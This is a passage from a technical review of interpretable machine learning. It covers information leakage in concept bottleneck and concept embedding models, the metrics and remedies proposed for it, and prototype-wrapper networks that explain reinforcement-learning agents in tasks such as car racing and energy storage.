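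Finally, a model's concept scores can leak a misleading shortcut. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave 75% of their training shapes a background colour that matched the correct answer. On test pictures without the colours, the resulting model still recognised the concepts accurately, about as well as a model trained on clean pictures, so measuring concept accuracy alone would not have revealed a problem. But the model was much worse at giving the right answer, even though the concepts completely determined the answer in this dataset. Its concept scores had apparently also carried the background colour, and the output layer had come to depend on it.

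### Concept embedding models

Some designs give each concept much more room for extra information. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) replaced each concept's single score with an embedding, which is a list of numbers. They wanted to avoid the accuracy loss that ordinary bottlenecks have when concepts are missing, while still letting people intervene.

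For each concept, the network computes two lists from the photograph, one for the case where the concept is present (c⁺) and one for the case where it is absent (c⁻). It also computes a probability p that the concept is present. The output layer receives a blend of the two lists:

ĉ = p × c⁺ + (1 − p) × c⁻

To intervene, a person sets p to 1 or 0, and the output layer then receives only the corresponding list. The display shows p, but the answer depends on ĉ. With 16 numbers for each concept, for example, the output layer would receive 1,792 numbers for the 112 bird concepts, while a reader would see only 112 values of p.

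In a two-number version of the sparrow example, c⁺ could be (1, u) and c⁻ could be (0, u), where u is 1 for a clay-colored sparrow and 0 for a Brewer's sparrow. If p is 0.8, the blend is (0.8, u), and correcting p to 1 changes it to (1, u). The first number equals p, as a concept score should, but the second identifies the species both before and after the correction.

Stronger training on the concepts does not prevent this leakage. The concept penalty depends only on p, so it can move a value of 0.8 closer to 1 without changing u, whatever the value of λ. Parisini and colleagues therefore describe concepts-task leakage as present in these models by design, and they also find interconcept leakage. *Measuring What Matters* independently reports a CTL of 0.098 and an ICL of 0.024 for a concept embedding model, about twice the 0.052 and 0.012 for an ordinary bottleneck. These figures come from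 a single training run.

Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero report that their models match or exceed the accuracy of ordinary networks and benefit more from corrections than standard bottlenecks do. A model with heavy leakage could produce both results. In the two-number example, the model is always right, both before and after the correction, because no correction changes u. The single-score version failed under the same correction only because one number carried both the concept and the leaked information. Good intervention results therefore show that corrections do not damage the model, but they cannot show that it reaches its answers through the concepts.

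The designers see some of this extra content as an advantage. They say the embeddings capture meaning "including and beyond their ground truth labels". For example, a "wing colour" embedding might distinguish pale brown from dark brown when the label is only "brown", and many people would accept that distinction as part of the concept. CTL counts it as leakage whenever it helps to predict the species, just as it would count the colour of a feeder.

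### What each measure can miss

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' own measure, the oracle impurity score (OIS), looks at leakage between concepts. For every pair of concepts, it trains a small network to predict the true value of concept j from the model's score for concept i, and records the AUC as aᵢⱼ. It then does the same starting from the true value of concept i, which gives bᵢⱼ. For k concepts,

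OIS = (2/k) × √(sum of all (aᵢⱼ − bᵢⱼ)²)

The OIS lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a model detects two unrelated concepts perfectly, but its score for the first also predicts the second with an AUC of 0.7 instead of 0.5, and its score for the second predicts the first with an AUC of 0.6. The differences from 0.5 are 0.2 and 0.1, which give an OIS of 0.22.

On the five hand-built scores with 16 slots, the OIS was 22.6%, compared with 4.7% for clean scores. Measures from research on separating independent factors in data gave almost the same results for both sets, and one gave 99.93% for each. The niche impurity score (NIS), a companion to the OIS, measures information spread across several scores. It tests whether the scores that have little correlation with a concept can together predict it.

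Neither measure uses the answer. In the sparrow example, the facing-left score and the true concept both predict "facing left" and "facing right" perfectly. Every difference is therefore zero, and so is the OIS, even though the score reveals the species. The OIS also counts missing information as impurity, so a model can look leaky just because it detects its concepts badly.

A concept score can show no measured impurity and still depend on the wrong part of the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) tested models of different depths on images of two objects, altering the input to see whether a concept score responded to changes outside the concept's region. Some models' scores were far more sensitive to these changes than others', but no model showed impurity on the OIS or NIS. This is consistent with the wing-pattern maps. If every sparrow with striped wings also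 has the same head, a wing score based on the head will match the labels perfectly until a bird has an unusual combination of wings and head.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* proposes a test called LEAK, which directly compares how accurately the model's concept scores and the concepts' true values predict the answer. It takes the concepts in order, starting with those whose true values correlate least with the answer, because they contain little legitimate information that could hide a leak. The final figure averages the cases where the scores predict better. In one illustration, a model identifies men by encoding the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

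Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025), in *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, use "leakage" somewhat differently, to mean decisions that relevant information does not support. Their measure, irrelevant concept contribution, is about how far a decision rests on irrelevant concepts. It works well for the sparrow example, where any contribution from "facing left" is suspect. It works less well when a relevant concept's score carries other information, because the contribution of a "striped crown" score that also responds to the feeder would still look proper. Schoen and colleagues report that models can match the best accuracy on commonly used image datasets with only relevant concepts contributing, so avoiding this kind of leakage need not reduce accuracy, though the result does not show what else the relevant scores contain.

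All the information-based measures also rely on mutual information, which researchers can only estimate from a finite set of photographs. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose another such measure and test it mainly on artificial data, where they can control how much leaks. They found that its stability depended on which classifier they used to look for the leaked information, and that XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the most reliable. A weak classifier may miss information that the model's own output layer uses, so a low estimate is weaker evidence than a high one.

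Averages can also hide a serious leak. If one of the 112 bird concepts leaked a full bit about the answer and the others leaked nothing, the average would be only 0.009 bits. CTL and ICL can also miss a leak that appears only when two concept scores are combined. Suppose two scores each contain a hidden digit, 0 or 1, that looks random, and the two digits match for one species and differ for the other. Neither score alone carries any information about the species or the other score, so CTL and ICL would both be zero, even though the two scores together would identify every bird.

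*Measuring What Matters* reports the lowest leakage for an energy-based concept model, which learns how well images, concepts and answers fit together. Its CTL was 0.002 and its ICL was zero to four decimal places, far below the ordinary bottleneck's. Its concept scores carry almost no extra information because the model predicts the answer from the image without depending on them.

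## Can leakage be removed without losing accuracy, and should it be?

Removing leakage need not lower accuracy if a model's named concepts contain all the information the task requires. Otherwise, a model without leakage will be less accurate than the best model that leaks, and one researcher now argues that models with incomplete concepts should keep some leakage.

### Yes-or-no concepts

A hard bottleneck passes only a yes or no for each concept to the output layer, removing the small differences between scores that carry hidden information. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) train the concept predictor and the output layer separately on the true concepts. For a new photograph, their model draws 200 sets of yes-or-no answers according to the predicted probabilities and averages the output layer's predictions over these sets. If "black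 wings" has a probability of 0.9, about 180 of the 200 sets include it. The average still depends on the probabilities, but the output layer was trained only on true concepts, so it could not learn a hidden code.

This method works badly if the model judges each concept separately. Suppose a wing is either black or brown, with equal probability. Separate draws give it both colours in a quarter of the sets and neither in another quarter. Havasi and colleagues therefore use an autoregressive predictor, which predicts the concepts in order and bases each prediction on the photograph and the answers already drawn. Once "black wings" has been drawn, the probability of "brown wings" can drop almost to zero.

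The table shows their results on birds with all 112 concepts. The first column is the percentage of photographs for which the model got every concept right. λ is the weight that joint training puts on concept errors.

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1 | 72.8 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1 | 82.1 |
| Hard | 68.0 | 79.5 |
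| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4 | 81.7 |

The autoregressive model comes within a point of the most accurate soft model and gets the concepts right far more often. Correcting its concepts also improves its answers, but corrections quickly make the joint models worse.

The comparison favours the hard models, though, because their output layer was a small neural network, while the soft models had only a weighted sum. The plain hard model and the independent soft model also learn concepts in the same way, so yes-or-no concepts cannot explain the gap between 48.1% and 68.0%. A likelier cause is that the hard model trained for 150 passes through the data and the soft one for 60. On a second task, using hospital records, both trained for 20 passes and got all the concepts right 38.7% of the time.

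The autoregressive model takes longer to train. Havasi and colleagues measured about 4.6 hours for the bird model, compared with 53 minutes for a soft model.

Linking the concepts to one another might cause new leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests this by shuffling the concept labels before training, so that they carry no information about the answer. Any accuracy above chance must then come from leakage. A model that links its concepts and a plain hard model both stayed at or near chance, while a label-free model with graded scores remained almost as accurate as before.

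*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) points out that irrelevant concepts can pass on unintended information even when they are hard (yes-or-no), as the random concepts did in Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment with digits. Hard concepts also can't make up for an incomplete concept list, which is why the hard models got nine in ten PartImageNet answers wrong.

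### Side channels

When the list of concepts is incomplete, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel that deliberately lets information bypass the named concepts. In the bird model, it consists of 100 unnamed yes-or-no values that the network infers from the photograph. When they trained models on only some of the concept groups, the side channel raised the hard model's accuracy to that of the leaky joint model.

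A user can switch this side channel off. A small extra network then estimates the unnamed values from the named concepts alone, and accuracy falls back to that of a hard model without a side channel. Havasi and colleagues also use the two modes to estimate how complete the list of concepts is:

completeness = I(Y;C) / I(Y;C,X)

Completeness is the information that the concepts C give about the answer Y, divided by the information that C and the photograph X together give about Y. If the concepts give 1.5 bits out of 2, completeness is 0.75.

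A model may use its side channel even when the concepts are sufficient for the task. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) measures this with a Sidechannel Independence Score, the percentage of answers that stay the same when the side channel's content is replaced with something that does not depend on the input. Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even when adding two handwritten digits, a task where the concepts fully determine the sum.

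Debot and Marra then add a training penalty for any difference between the answers with and without the side channel. On photographs of celebrities, the accuracy of a model that predicts whether a face is "young" from a weighted sum fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%. Its largest weights moved from unnamed numbers to concepts such as "gray hair".

On the digit sums, models with simple output layers were accurate only when they depended completely on the side channel, and very inaccurate when they didn't use it. A weighted sum of the concepts could not express the rule for the answer, so the accurate models had to compute it through the side channel. Models with neural networks as output layers could reach high accuracy without the side channel, but a reader cannot follow how such a layer combines the concepts.

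A side channel can also add little information where the concepts are enough to identify the class. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a side channel trained on pictures of clothing was almost constant for trousers, which the concepts could identify, but varied for shirts and T-shirts, which they could not.

### Penalties on extra information

Other remedies keep graded scores and add a penalty during training. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, observe that ordinary training requires each score to contain information about its concept but does not stop it from containing other information.

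Their minimal concept bottleneck gives every yes-or-no concept a fixed target, +3 if it is present and -3 if it is absent. The penalty is

γ × sum over all concepts of ½(zⱼ − tⱼ)²

where zⱼ is the encoder's score for concept j, tⱼ is its target, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a left-facing clay-colored sparrow scores 4 and a left-facing Brewer's sparrow scores 2. Each score is 1 away from the target, so each adds ½ to the sum. Moving both to 3 removes the penalty, along with the difference that identified the species. The model also adds random noise to every score, which blurs any small differences that remain.

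The formula comes from the more general aim of making I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ) zero, so that once someone knows whether the concept is present, the photograph adds no information about the score. Almudévar and colleagues compare the distribution of scores expected from the photograph with the distribution expected from the concept alone, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. When both are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the divergence is half the squared distance between their centres.

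They left some properties off each concept list and measured how much the scores revealed about the omitted properties. In the table, leakage is the share of the uncertainty about the omitted properties that the scores remove, beyond what the true concepts would remove. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Ordinary: leakage | Ordinary: accuracy | Strong penalty: leakage | Strong penalty: accuracy |
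|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 18.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 30.1 |
| MPI3D | 28.1 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 24.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 | 73.8 | 17.6 | 70.5 |
| Birds | 3.8 | 77.6 | 2.4 | 73.5 |
| Animals | 1.4 | 91.1 | 0.7 | 88.7 |

In Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn scenes, the task is to name an object's shape, but the concepts contain almost no information about shape. Models that pass on only yes-or-no concepts reach 29.7% accuracy, so the strong penalty reduces accuracy to about what the concepts can support. Almudévar and colleagues consider this loss necessary and argue that it shouldn't count against the method. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the penalty lowered accuracy by 3.3 points and removed very little leakage.

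With a weak penalty, the Shapes3D model is still 100% accurate. The concepts cannot support that accuracy, so the scores must still reveal the shape, and the trade-off remains. Measured leakage is only 2.5%, but the measure covers only the colours of the floor and wall, so it doesn't detect this. Different measures can also give different results for the same design. The energy-based model, which had almost no leakage in *Measuring What Matters*, scored 47.1% here, slightly more than the black box's 45.5%.

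Moreau and colleagues penalise the measured leakage directly. For each concept, their loss is

L_leak = [(I(Ĉ;Y) − I(C;Y)) / H(Y)]²

The term in brackets is the same difference that CTL averages, divided by the total uncertainty about the answer. They estimate it by fitting smooth curves to the scores, so that training can reduce it gradually. On news items, adding this loss cut leakage about the answer by 73%, from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell only from 98.18% to 97.97%.

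On 15 species of birds, the full model scored 79.3%, compared with 91.3% for the black box. The leakage loss is unlikely to explain the gap, because two other jointly trained concept models that did not use it reached about 70%. Like CTL, the loss measures leakage one concept at a time and can miss it when it appears only in combinations of concepts.

### How leakage can fall while accuracy rises

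*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) reports less leakage and higher accuracy. Its training objective rewards concept scores for information about the answer and penalises them for information about the input. For a jointly trained soft model on birds, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.6% and the oracle impurity score fell from 4.69% to 2.00%. On aPY, a more varied set of photographs, accuracy rose from 79.7% to 86.0%, close to the black box's 86.6%.

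Such gains are possible when a model is much less accurate than its concepts allow. The 112 bird concepts completely determine the species, so a model's mistakes come from misjudging the concepts or from memorising details of its training photographs. A penalty that discourages memorisation can improve accuracy on new photographs.

Galliamov and colleagues support this explanation with a proof that a sufficiently small penalty gives a better guarantee on new data. But for the roughly 6,000 training photographs of birds, the proof applies only to penalty weights below about 0.002, and their experiments used 0.5. Two other findings suggest that a tighter bottleneck is not the whole explanation. The penalised versions' scores carried more information about the input than the ordinary bottleneck's, although the penalty should make them carry less. Raising the penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.9 also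 hardly changed accuracy. Some of the improvement may come from the random noise that the penalised versions add to the scores, a common way to prevent memorisation.

Longer training improved accuracy more than the penalty did. The main comparison used 100 passes through the data. After 1,000 passes, the ordinary bird model reached 79.5% and the best penalised one 81.0%, so the longer training added 8.7 points and the penalty added 1.5.

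Part of the reported fall in leakage may reflect better concept detection. The oracle impurity score also counts missed concepts as impurity, and Galliamov and colleagues' penalised model detected concepts slightly better.

A more flexible output layer can also reduce leakage without lowering accuracy. Moreau and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a layer that learns a separate curve for each concept's effect on each answer. On news items, this halved the error in concept detection and reduced leakage by 30%, with accuracy almost unchanged at about 98%, because the encoder no longer distorted its scores to compensate for an output layer that was too simple. On birds, the new layer and the leakage loss together raised accuracy 13 points above independent training. The model leaked slightly less than the independent one with a small encoder (0.026 against 0.032) but more with a larger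 encoder (0.045 against 0.025).

### The case for keeping some leakage

In a 2026 position paper, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Concept lists are usually incomplete, which limits accuracy. If users won't accept that limit, the missing information has to reach the answer some other way.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it supplies this information without interfering with corrections. The definition splits each concept's representation into a part that changes when a person corrects the concept, C̄ᵢ, and a residual that stays the same, Rᵢ. R stands for all the residuals together, and the subscript −i means "all concepts except i". Benign leakage has two properties:

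- *Sufficiency*: I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). The residuals contain everything the photograph reveals about the answer that the concepts leave out.
- *Localization*: I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ). The correctable part of a concept adds as much information about the answer as the true concept would.

A model cannot tell lizards from salamanders by "four legs" and "long tail" alone. If it also has an unnamed number that is 1 for animals with scales and 0 for others, that leakage is sufficient to tell them apart. When a person corrects the tail score, the unnamed number stays the same and the answer is still right. If the tail score itself carried the information about scales, at 0.9 for lizards and 0.7 for salamanders, correcting it would erase that information.

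To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the usual training:

L_int = average of −log P(y | g(x | C := c))

Here g(x | C := c) is the concept layer after someone has set every named concept to its true value, and P is the probability the output layer then gives to the correct answer y. The loss is 0.22 when P is 0.8 and 2.30 when P is 0.1, so the model learns to answer well after corrections. Havasi and colleagues' side-channel model also gives its output layer the true concepts during training, which may explain why corrections worked nearly as well for it as for a model with the full list.

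If corrections change only the named part, the lowest value that L_int can reach is

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C)

The data determine H(Y|C), so training can lower the loss only by increasing I(Y;R|C), the quantity in the sufficiency condition. This proof assumes localization. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that localization will occur because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the corrected value is simpler than storing the same concept again elsewhere.

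The main test is the earlier comparison on birds, which used 22 of the 112 concepts. A hybrid with 500 unnamed units, trained with L_int, identified 73.31% of the birds, while an independently trained model identified 47.61%. The two detected the concepts about equally well, with an average AUC of 93.65% for the hybrid and 93.90% for the independent model. Corrections clearly improved the hybrid trained with L_int but barely helped one trained without it.

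Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid shared 4.31 of its top five with the independent model, but only 2.01 without L_int. Two independent models that differed only in their random starting values shared 4.45, which is not significantly different from the hybrid's 4.31. The correction results followed the same pattern on four other tasks, including one that kept only 9 of 85 animal concepts.

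### What a reader can learn from a leaky model

These results show that leakage doesn't necessarily impair corrections or concept detection. They are much weaker evidence that the named concepts explain the answers, because a list of the five largest weights omits the combined effect of all the others. Suppose five named concepts each have a weight of 2 and 500 unnamed units each have a weight of 0.1. The five largest weights would match those of a leak-free model. But if all the concepts and units were fully active, the named concepts would contribute 10 points and the unnamed units 50.

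The accuracy figures suggest that the unnamed units matter a great deal. The hybrid's accuracy is 25.7 percentage points higher than the independent model's, so on at least 25.7% of the photographs the hybrid is right and the independent model is wrong. For most of those photographs, the 22 concepts were probably not enough, and the hybrid's display cannot show what else it used.

As with concept embedding models, successful corrections do not show that the explanation is complete. In one of Espinosa Zarlenga's own experiments, an ordinary network trained with L_int, but with no penalty for wrong concepts and no bottleneck, also learned to respond to corrections.

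Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that people who see only the concept scores cannot fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning, but replies that an incomplete list of concepts limits leak-free models too. This reply conflates explaining why an animal is a reptile with explaining why the model answered "reptile". If a leak-free model has concepts only for legs and tails, its scores cannot explain why the animal is a reptile, but they do account for the model's answer. When the model is wrong, a reader can see that it had no concept for scales. The leaky model is right more often, but if one of its unnamed units responds to a bird feeder, the named scores will not reveal it. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern, but treats them as a problem with neural networks in general.

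Parisini and colleagues conclude the opposite, that leakage undermines the interpretability of concept models, and find that models with more leakage respond worse to corrections. The two sets of results are compatible because a correction in an ordinary bottleneck overwrites the same number that carries the leaked information, while the hybrid keeps that information in separate units that the correction doesn't change.

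The better model therefore depends on what the explanation is for. A radiologist who wants to correct a misread feature or give the model a hint is better served by an accurate leaky model, provided that tests confirm corrections help. An auditor who has to establish which facts produced a decision needs a model with little leakage, or at least a measure of how often the unnamed path changes the answer. So does a doctor who uses the weights to learn which symptoms accompany a disease.

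Besides low leakage, the auditor needs each score to measure the concept it is named after. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shows that a concept layer can misrepresent its concepts even when a leakage measure is zero. If a model wrongly scores a bird's wings as striped, a leak-free output layer will still pass that mistake on to the answer.

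## What happens when an agent must act through prototypes?

A prototype agent compares its whole situation with a few stored situations and acts according to how well they match. A racing agent, for example, compares complete scenes, whereas ProtoPNet looks for parts such as a wing or a breast anywhere in a photograph. The best-known prototype agent design, the Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net), loses little or no reward in most of the tasks where researchers have tried it, because it keeps nearly all of a black-box agent that has already learned the task.

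### Wrapping a trained agent

Kenny and colleagues keep the trained agent's encoder unchanged and replace only its final layer, which used to turn the encoder's numbers into actions. Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco, in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, set out the calculation that takes its place:

1. The encoder turns the current state s into a list of numbers, z = f(s).
2. For each action i and each of its stored examples j, a small transformation network turns z into another list, zᵢⱼ = hᵢⱼ(z).
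3. ProtoPNet's logarithmic formula scores how close zᵢⱼ is to the corresponding list for the example, pᵢⱼ.
4. The action is a weighted sum of these scores, aᵢ = sum over j of Wᵢⱼ × similarity(zᵢⱼ, pᵢⱼ).

People choose the examples and set the weights W by hand. Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems*, used the same design to control a solar plant with a battery and a hydrogen store. Their example for charging the battery is an hour with cheap electricity, plenty of sun and little charge left. Their example for discharging is an hour with expensive electricity, little sun and a full battery. They gave the charging example a weight of 1 and the discharging example a weight of -1, so

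battery power = similarity to charging example − similarity to discharging example

Suppose the current hour is at a squared distance of 0.1 from the charging example and 2 from the discharging example. The similarities are about 2.40 and 0.41, so the battery charges at a rate of 1.99. Xiong and colleagues set the weights by hand because training might otherwise connect one example to several actions, which would leave readers unable to tell what the example stood for.

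To train the wrapper, the designers run the original agent and record its action in each state. They then adjust the transformation networks until the wrapper's actions match the recorded ones, keeping the encoder, the examples and the weights fixed. Because the wrapper is trained only to imitate the original agent, it doesn't have to learn how to earn a reward by trial and error.

### What a high similarity means

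Training requires only that the scores reproduce the original agent's actions, so the amount of braking in a scene determines how similar to the braking example the scene should be. A high braking score therefore doesn't have to mean that the road ahead looks like the road in the example, though a reader will naturally think it does. Suppose the brake has one example, with a weight of 1. If the original agent braked at 0.5 in some scene, the transformation network has to place that scene at a squared distance of about 1.5 from the example. If the agent braked at 0.1, the squared distance has to be about 9.5.

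The original agent already contains a calculation that would roughly do this. Its final layer computed the brake output as a weighted sum of the numbers in z, and Borzillo and colleagues describe each transformation network as a single linear layer, which can compute the same sum. A network that kept only this sum would treat two scenes as alike whenever the original agent would brake about equally hard in both, even if one showed a sharp bend and the other a patch of grass. Trained wrappers may not work this way, but the training does not prevent it.

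With one example per action, a reader also learns little from the scores beyond what the action is. Anyone who knows that the car is braking at 0.5 can calculate the braking score, and the picture beside it is the same every time the car brakes. Several examples per action would be more informative, because the car could brake for different kinds of scenes at different times.

Even a match that a person would recognise explains only the last step. The wrapper doesn't show how the encoder recognises the road, the bend and the car's position. Suppose the original agent had accidentally learned to brake whenever a red billboard appeared. The wrapper would learn to imitate this by placing billboard scenes close to the braking example. The display would then show a bend, with no indication that the billboard had triggered the braking.

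*ProtoX* (Ragodos, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which explains agents that play games such as Super Mario, builds visual likeness into training. It first trains its own encoder on recorded frames to treat two frames as similar if they occur close together in time and the agent takes the same action in both, and as dissimilar otherwise. A further layer can then bring some scenes closer together, but a penalty discourages it from changing the distances much.

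An agent often does the same thing in scenes that look different, so the further layer represents a frame of Mario jumping over a green pipe as similar to a frame of him jumping over a hole. Ragodos and colleagues call this scenario similarity and consider it the more valuable kind, since it makes the user think about what the two scenes have in common. That works for a pipe and a hole, which are both obstacles, but if two scenes shared only the button the agent pressed, the match would not explain why the agent pressed it.

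ProtoX is also a post-hoc method. It learns to copy an agent from recordings and explains the copy, while the original agent still plays the game. PW-Net's advantage is that its wrapper drives the car, so its scores produce the actions.

### Rewards with a trained encoder

Vamshi and Yang compared wrapped agents with black boxes on six simulated tasks. In Car Racing and the table-tennis game Pong, the agent receives raw pixels. The other four tasks are making a two-legged robot walk, landing a lunar module, swinging up a jointed pendulum (Acrobot) and getting a humanoid to stand. In these, the agent receives physical quantities such as positions and speeds. The table gives average rewards, where higher is better. Acrobot's are negative because the agent loses a point for every step.

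| Task | Black box | PW-Net | Automatic examples | Jointly learned prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 219.56 | 220.72 | 220.91 | -10.23 |
| Pong | 12.07 | 10.72 | 14.96 | 8.64 |
| Bipedal Walker | 312.32 | 308.27 | 312.10 | 197.85 |
| Lunar Lander | 214.75 | 216.38 | 218.01 | 131.01 |
| Acrobot | -85.54 | -84.67 | -83.12 | – |
| Humanoid Standup | 74,931 | 74,980 | 75,113 | – |

PW-Net closely matches the black box in every task except Pong, where it scores about a tenth less. Its small gains over the black box in other tasks mean little. On Humanoid Standup, for example, the 50-point difference is far smaller than the uncertainty of more than 800 points in each score.

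Vamshi and Yang took PW-Net's results for Car Racing and Pong from the 2023 paper because they could not faithfully repeat the human selection of examples. They did remeasure the black boxes, so small differences in these two rows may come from comparing separate experiments. Borzillo and colleagues also report a score of 10.72 for PW-Net on Pong and 11.94 for a black box, so PW-Net's lower score there does not depend on the new measurement.

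In the other four tasks, Vamshi and Yang generated the examples by rule instead of having someone pick them by looking at scenes. One rule takes an idealised action, such as one control at full strength and the rest at zero, and finds the recorded state that best fits it. Another averages all the states in which the agent took a certain action. These four rows show that an agent can act through stored states without losing reward, but they do not show that examples a person finds meaningful are enough.

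With automatically chosen examples, the wrapped Pong agent scores 14.96, well above the agent it imitates. Vamshi and Yang suggest that comparison with representative examples helps the wrapper generalise. This is possible, since the wrapper is not an exact copy. In Borzillo and colleagues' experiments, PW-Net chose the same Pong action as the original agent 88.9% of the time. Some of the different choices won't matter, because several of Pong's six actions have the same effect on the paddle. Others may happen to correct the original agent's mistakes.

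### Choosing examples automatically

Vamshi and Yang's method chooses the examples automatically instead of relying on a person. It runs the trained agent, records the encoder's output in each state and labels the state with the agent's strongest action. In Car Racing the labels are accelerate, brake, left and right. A small network then learns to place recorded states with the same label close together and those with different labels far apart. Each label has a learned centre, and the recorded state nearest to it becomes the label's only example. The wrapper then trains with these examples fixed.

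The arrangement also has to preserve the shape of the data. Vamshi and Yang assume that the encoder's outputs lie on a curved surface that is nearly flat in any small region. Around selected states, they fit a flat three-dimensional patch to the neighbours and add another neighbour only if the patch still describes all of them well. They then measure how far one state lies from another along the patch, p, and how far it lies off the patch, o. The similarity of the two states is

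s = 1/(1 + o²)^Nₐ × 1/(1 + p)^N_b

where Nₐ and N_b set how quickly similarity falls in each direction. With Nₐ = 4 and N_b = 0.5, values used in their experiments, a state one unit away along the patch has a similarity of 0.71, while a state one unit off it has a similarity of only 0.06. If these similarities are the same in both directions, training aims to place the two states at distances of 0.59 and 1.88. States that vary smoothly into one another therefore stay together, and an unusual state is less likely to become an example.

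For the walker and the humanoid, the labels record which control the agent uses most strongly but not its direction. The humanoid has 17 joint controls, so an example for one of them may show the joint bending or straightening. The example is also a long list of measurements, which few people could interpret without an animation of the body.

Adding prototypes does not always increase an agent's reward. When Vamshi and Yang added more, the walker's reward rose and then levelled off, but the Pong agent's reward rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to noise that the encoder introduces when it processes pixels.

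### Learning the prototypes during training

The jointly learned version in the rewards table learns its prototypes while it learns to imitate the agent, and all the prototypes share one transformation network. Its reward on Car Racing is -10.23, compared with 220.72 for the ordinary wrapper. Vamshi and Yang conclude that choosing the examples should be a separate stage.

Borzillo and colleagues' results suggest a narrower explanation. Their version, Shared-PW-Net, learns its prototypes during training and still matches the black box. Different actions can share prototypes from a common pool. Each action has two or three slots, and training gradually assigns one prototype to each slot. The prototypes start from typical states instead of random numbers. For each action, the researchers take the states where the original agent used that action more strongly than average, cluster them and start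 from the cluster centres. Later in training, they repeatedly replace each prototype with the nearest recorded state, which is ProtoPNet's projection step.

The table gives their Car Racing results. Imitation error is the average squared difference between the wrapper's actions and the original agent's.

| Agent | Reward | Imitation error |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 218.41 | – |
| PW-Net | 218.57 | 0.06 |
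| Shared-PW-Net, 6 prototypes | 219.35 | 0.44 |
| Shared-PW-Net, 4 prototypes, random start | 211.48 | 4.14 |
| Simple learned version, repeated projection | 111.97 | 2.88 |
| Simple learned version, projection at the end | 112.05 | 343.80 |

The last row is nominally the same design that scored -10.23 in Vamshi and Yang's experiments. The 122-point gap between the two results suggests that the design's performance depends heavily on the details of training. Shared-PW-Net is much more stable. With the cluster-based start, it scored between 219.05 and 219.35 on Car Racing in all four settings that Borzillo and colleagues tried. Learned prototypes can therefore work, but a simple way of learning them can fail badly even when the encoder is already good.

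The imitation errors show why agents are harder to assess than classifiers. Shared-PW-Net with four prototypes and a random start imitates the original agent less accurately than the simple version with repeated projection, yet it earns almost twice the reward. Imitation error is averaged over recorded states, so a mistake on a straight road counts as much as the same mistake on a bend. The average also leaves out states the original agent never visited. If a small error takes the car off the road, the wrapper has to act in scenes on which it had little or no training.

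Sharing prototypes between actions makes explanations less specific. In a model with six prototypes and three slots per action, Borzillo and colleagues found that one picture supported both steering left and accelerating, and two others supported both steering right and braking. They reasonably interpret these prototypes as road conditions, such as an approaching curve, in which a driver might do both. But a reader who sees only the picture can't tell which features support steering and which support braking.

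### A larger loss in energy storage

Xiong and colleagues' test outside games uses a simulated solar plant. Once an hour for a day, the agent decides whether to store or sell energy. Its reward is the income from sales minus the costs of using the equipment. The researchers varied which energy stores the plant had and whether using them cost anything.

| Equipment | Black box | Wrapper |
|---|---|---|
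| Battery and hydrogen, with costs | 12.42 | 7.43 |
| Battery and hydrogen, without costs | 24.44 | 23.63 |
| Battery only, with costs | 14.70 | 15.69 |
| Hydrogen only, with costs | 7.66 | 7.48 |

In the most realistic case, with both stores and all the costs, the wrapper loses 40% of the reward. The size of this loss is uncertain because the wrapper's results varied by about 3 points between runs, but the loss is far smaller in the other three cases. The wrapper imitated the agent about as accurately with costs as without them, with imitation errors of 4.92 and 4.97. The loss is probably larger with costs because the same small errors reduce the reward more when every start-up and every deep discharge wears out equipment.

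The version with learned prototypes failed, with average rewards between about -5,000 and -7,700. This supports Vamshi and Yang's caution about learning prototypes jointly, though Xiong and colleagues did not try an approach like Shared-PW-Net's.

The plant's state consists of only six quantities, including the price, the solar output and the energy in each store. Rudin argues that for structured data like this, a model people can read directly may perform as well as a neural network. A short list of rules about price and charge might therefore work without an opaque encoder. However, VIPER, a standard method that finds such rules by training a decision tree to imitate an agent, did poorly in Vamshi and Yang's tests. It scored -92 on Bipedal Walker and -423 on Lunar Lander, where the black boxes scored 312 and 215.

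### Learning through prototypes from the start

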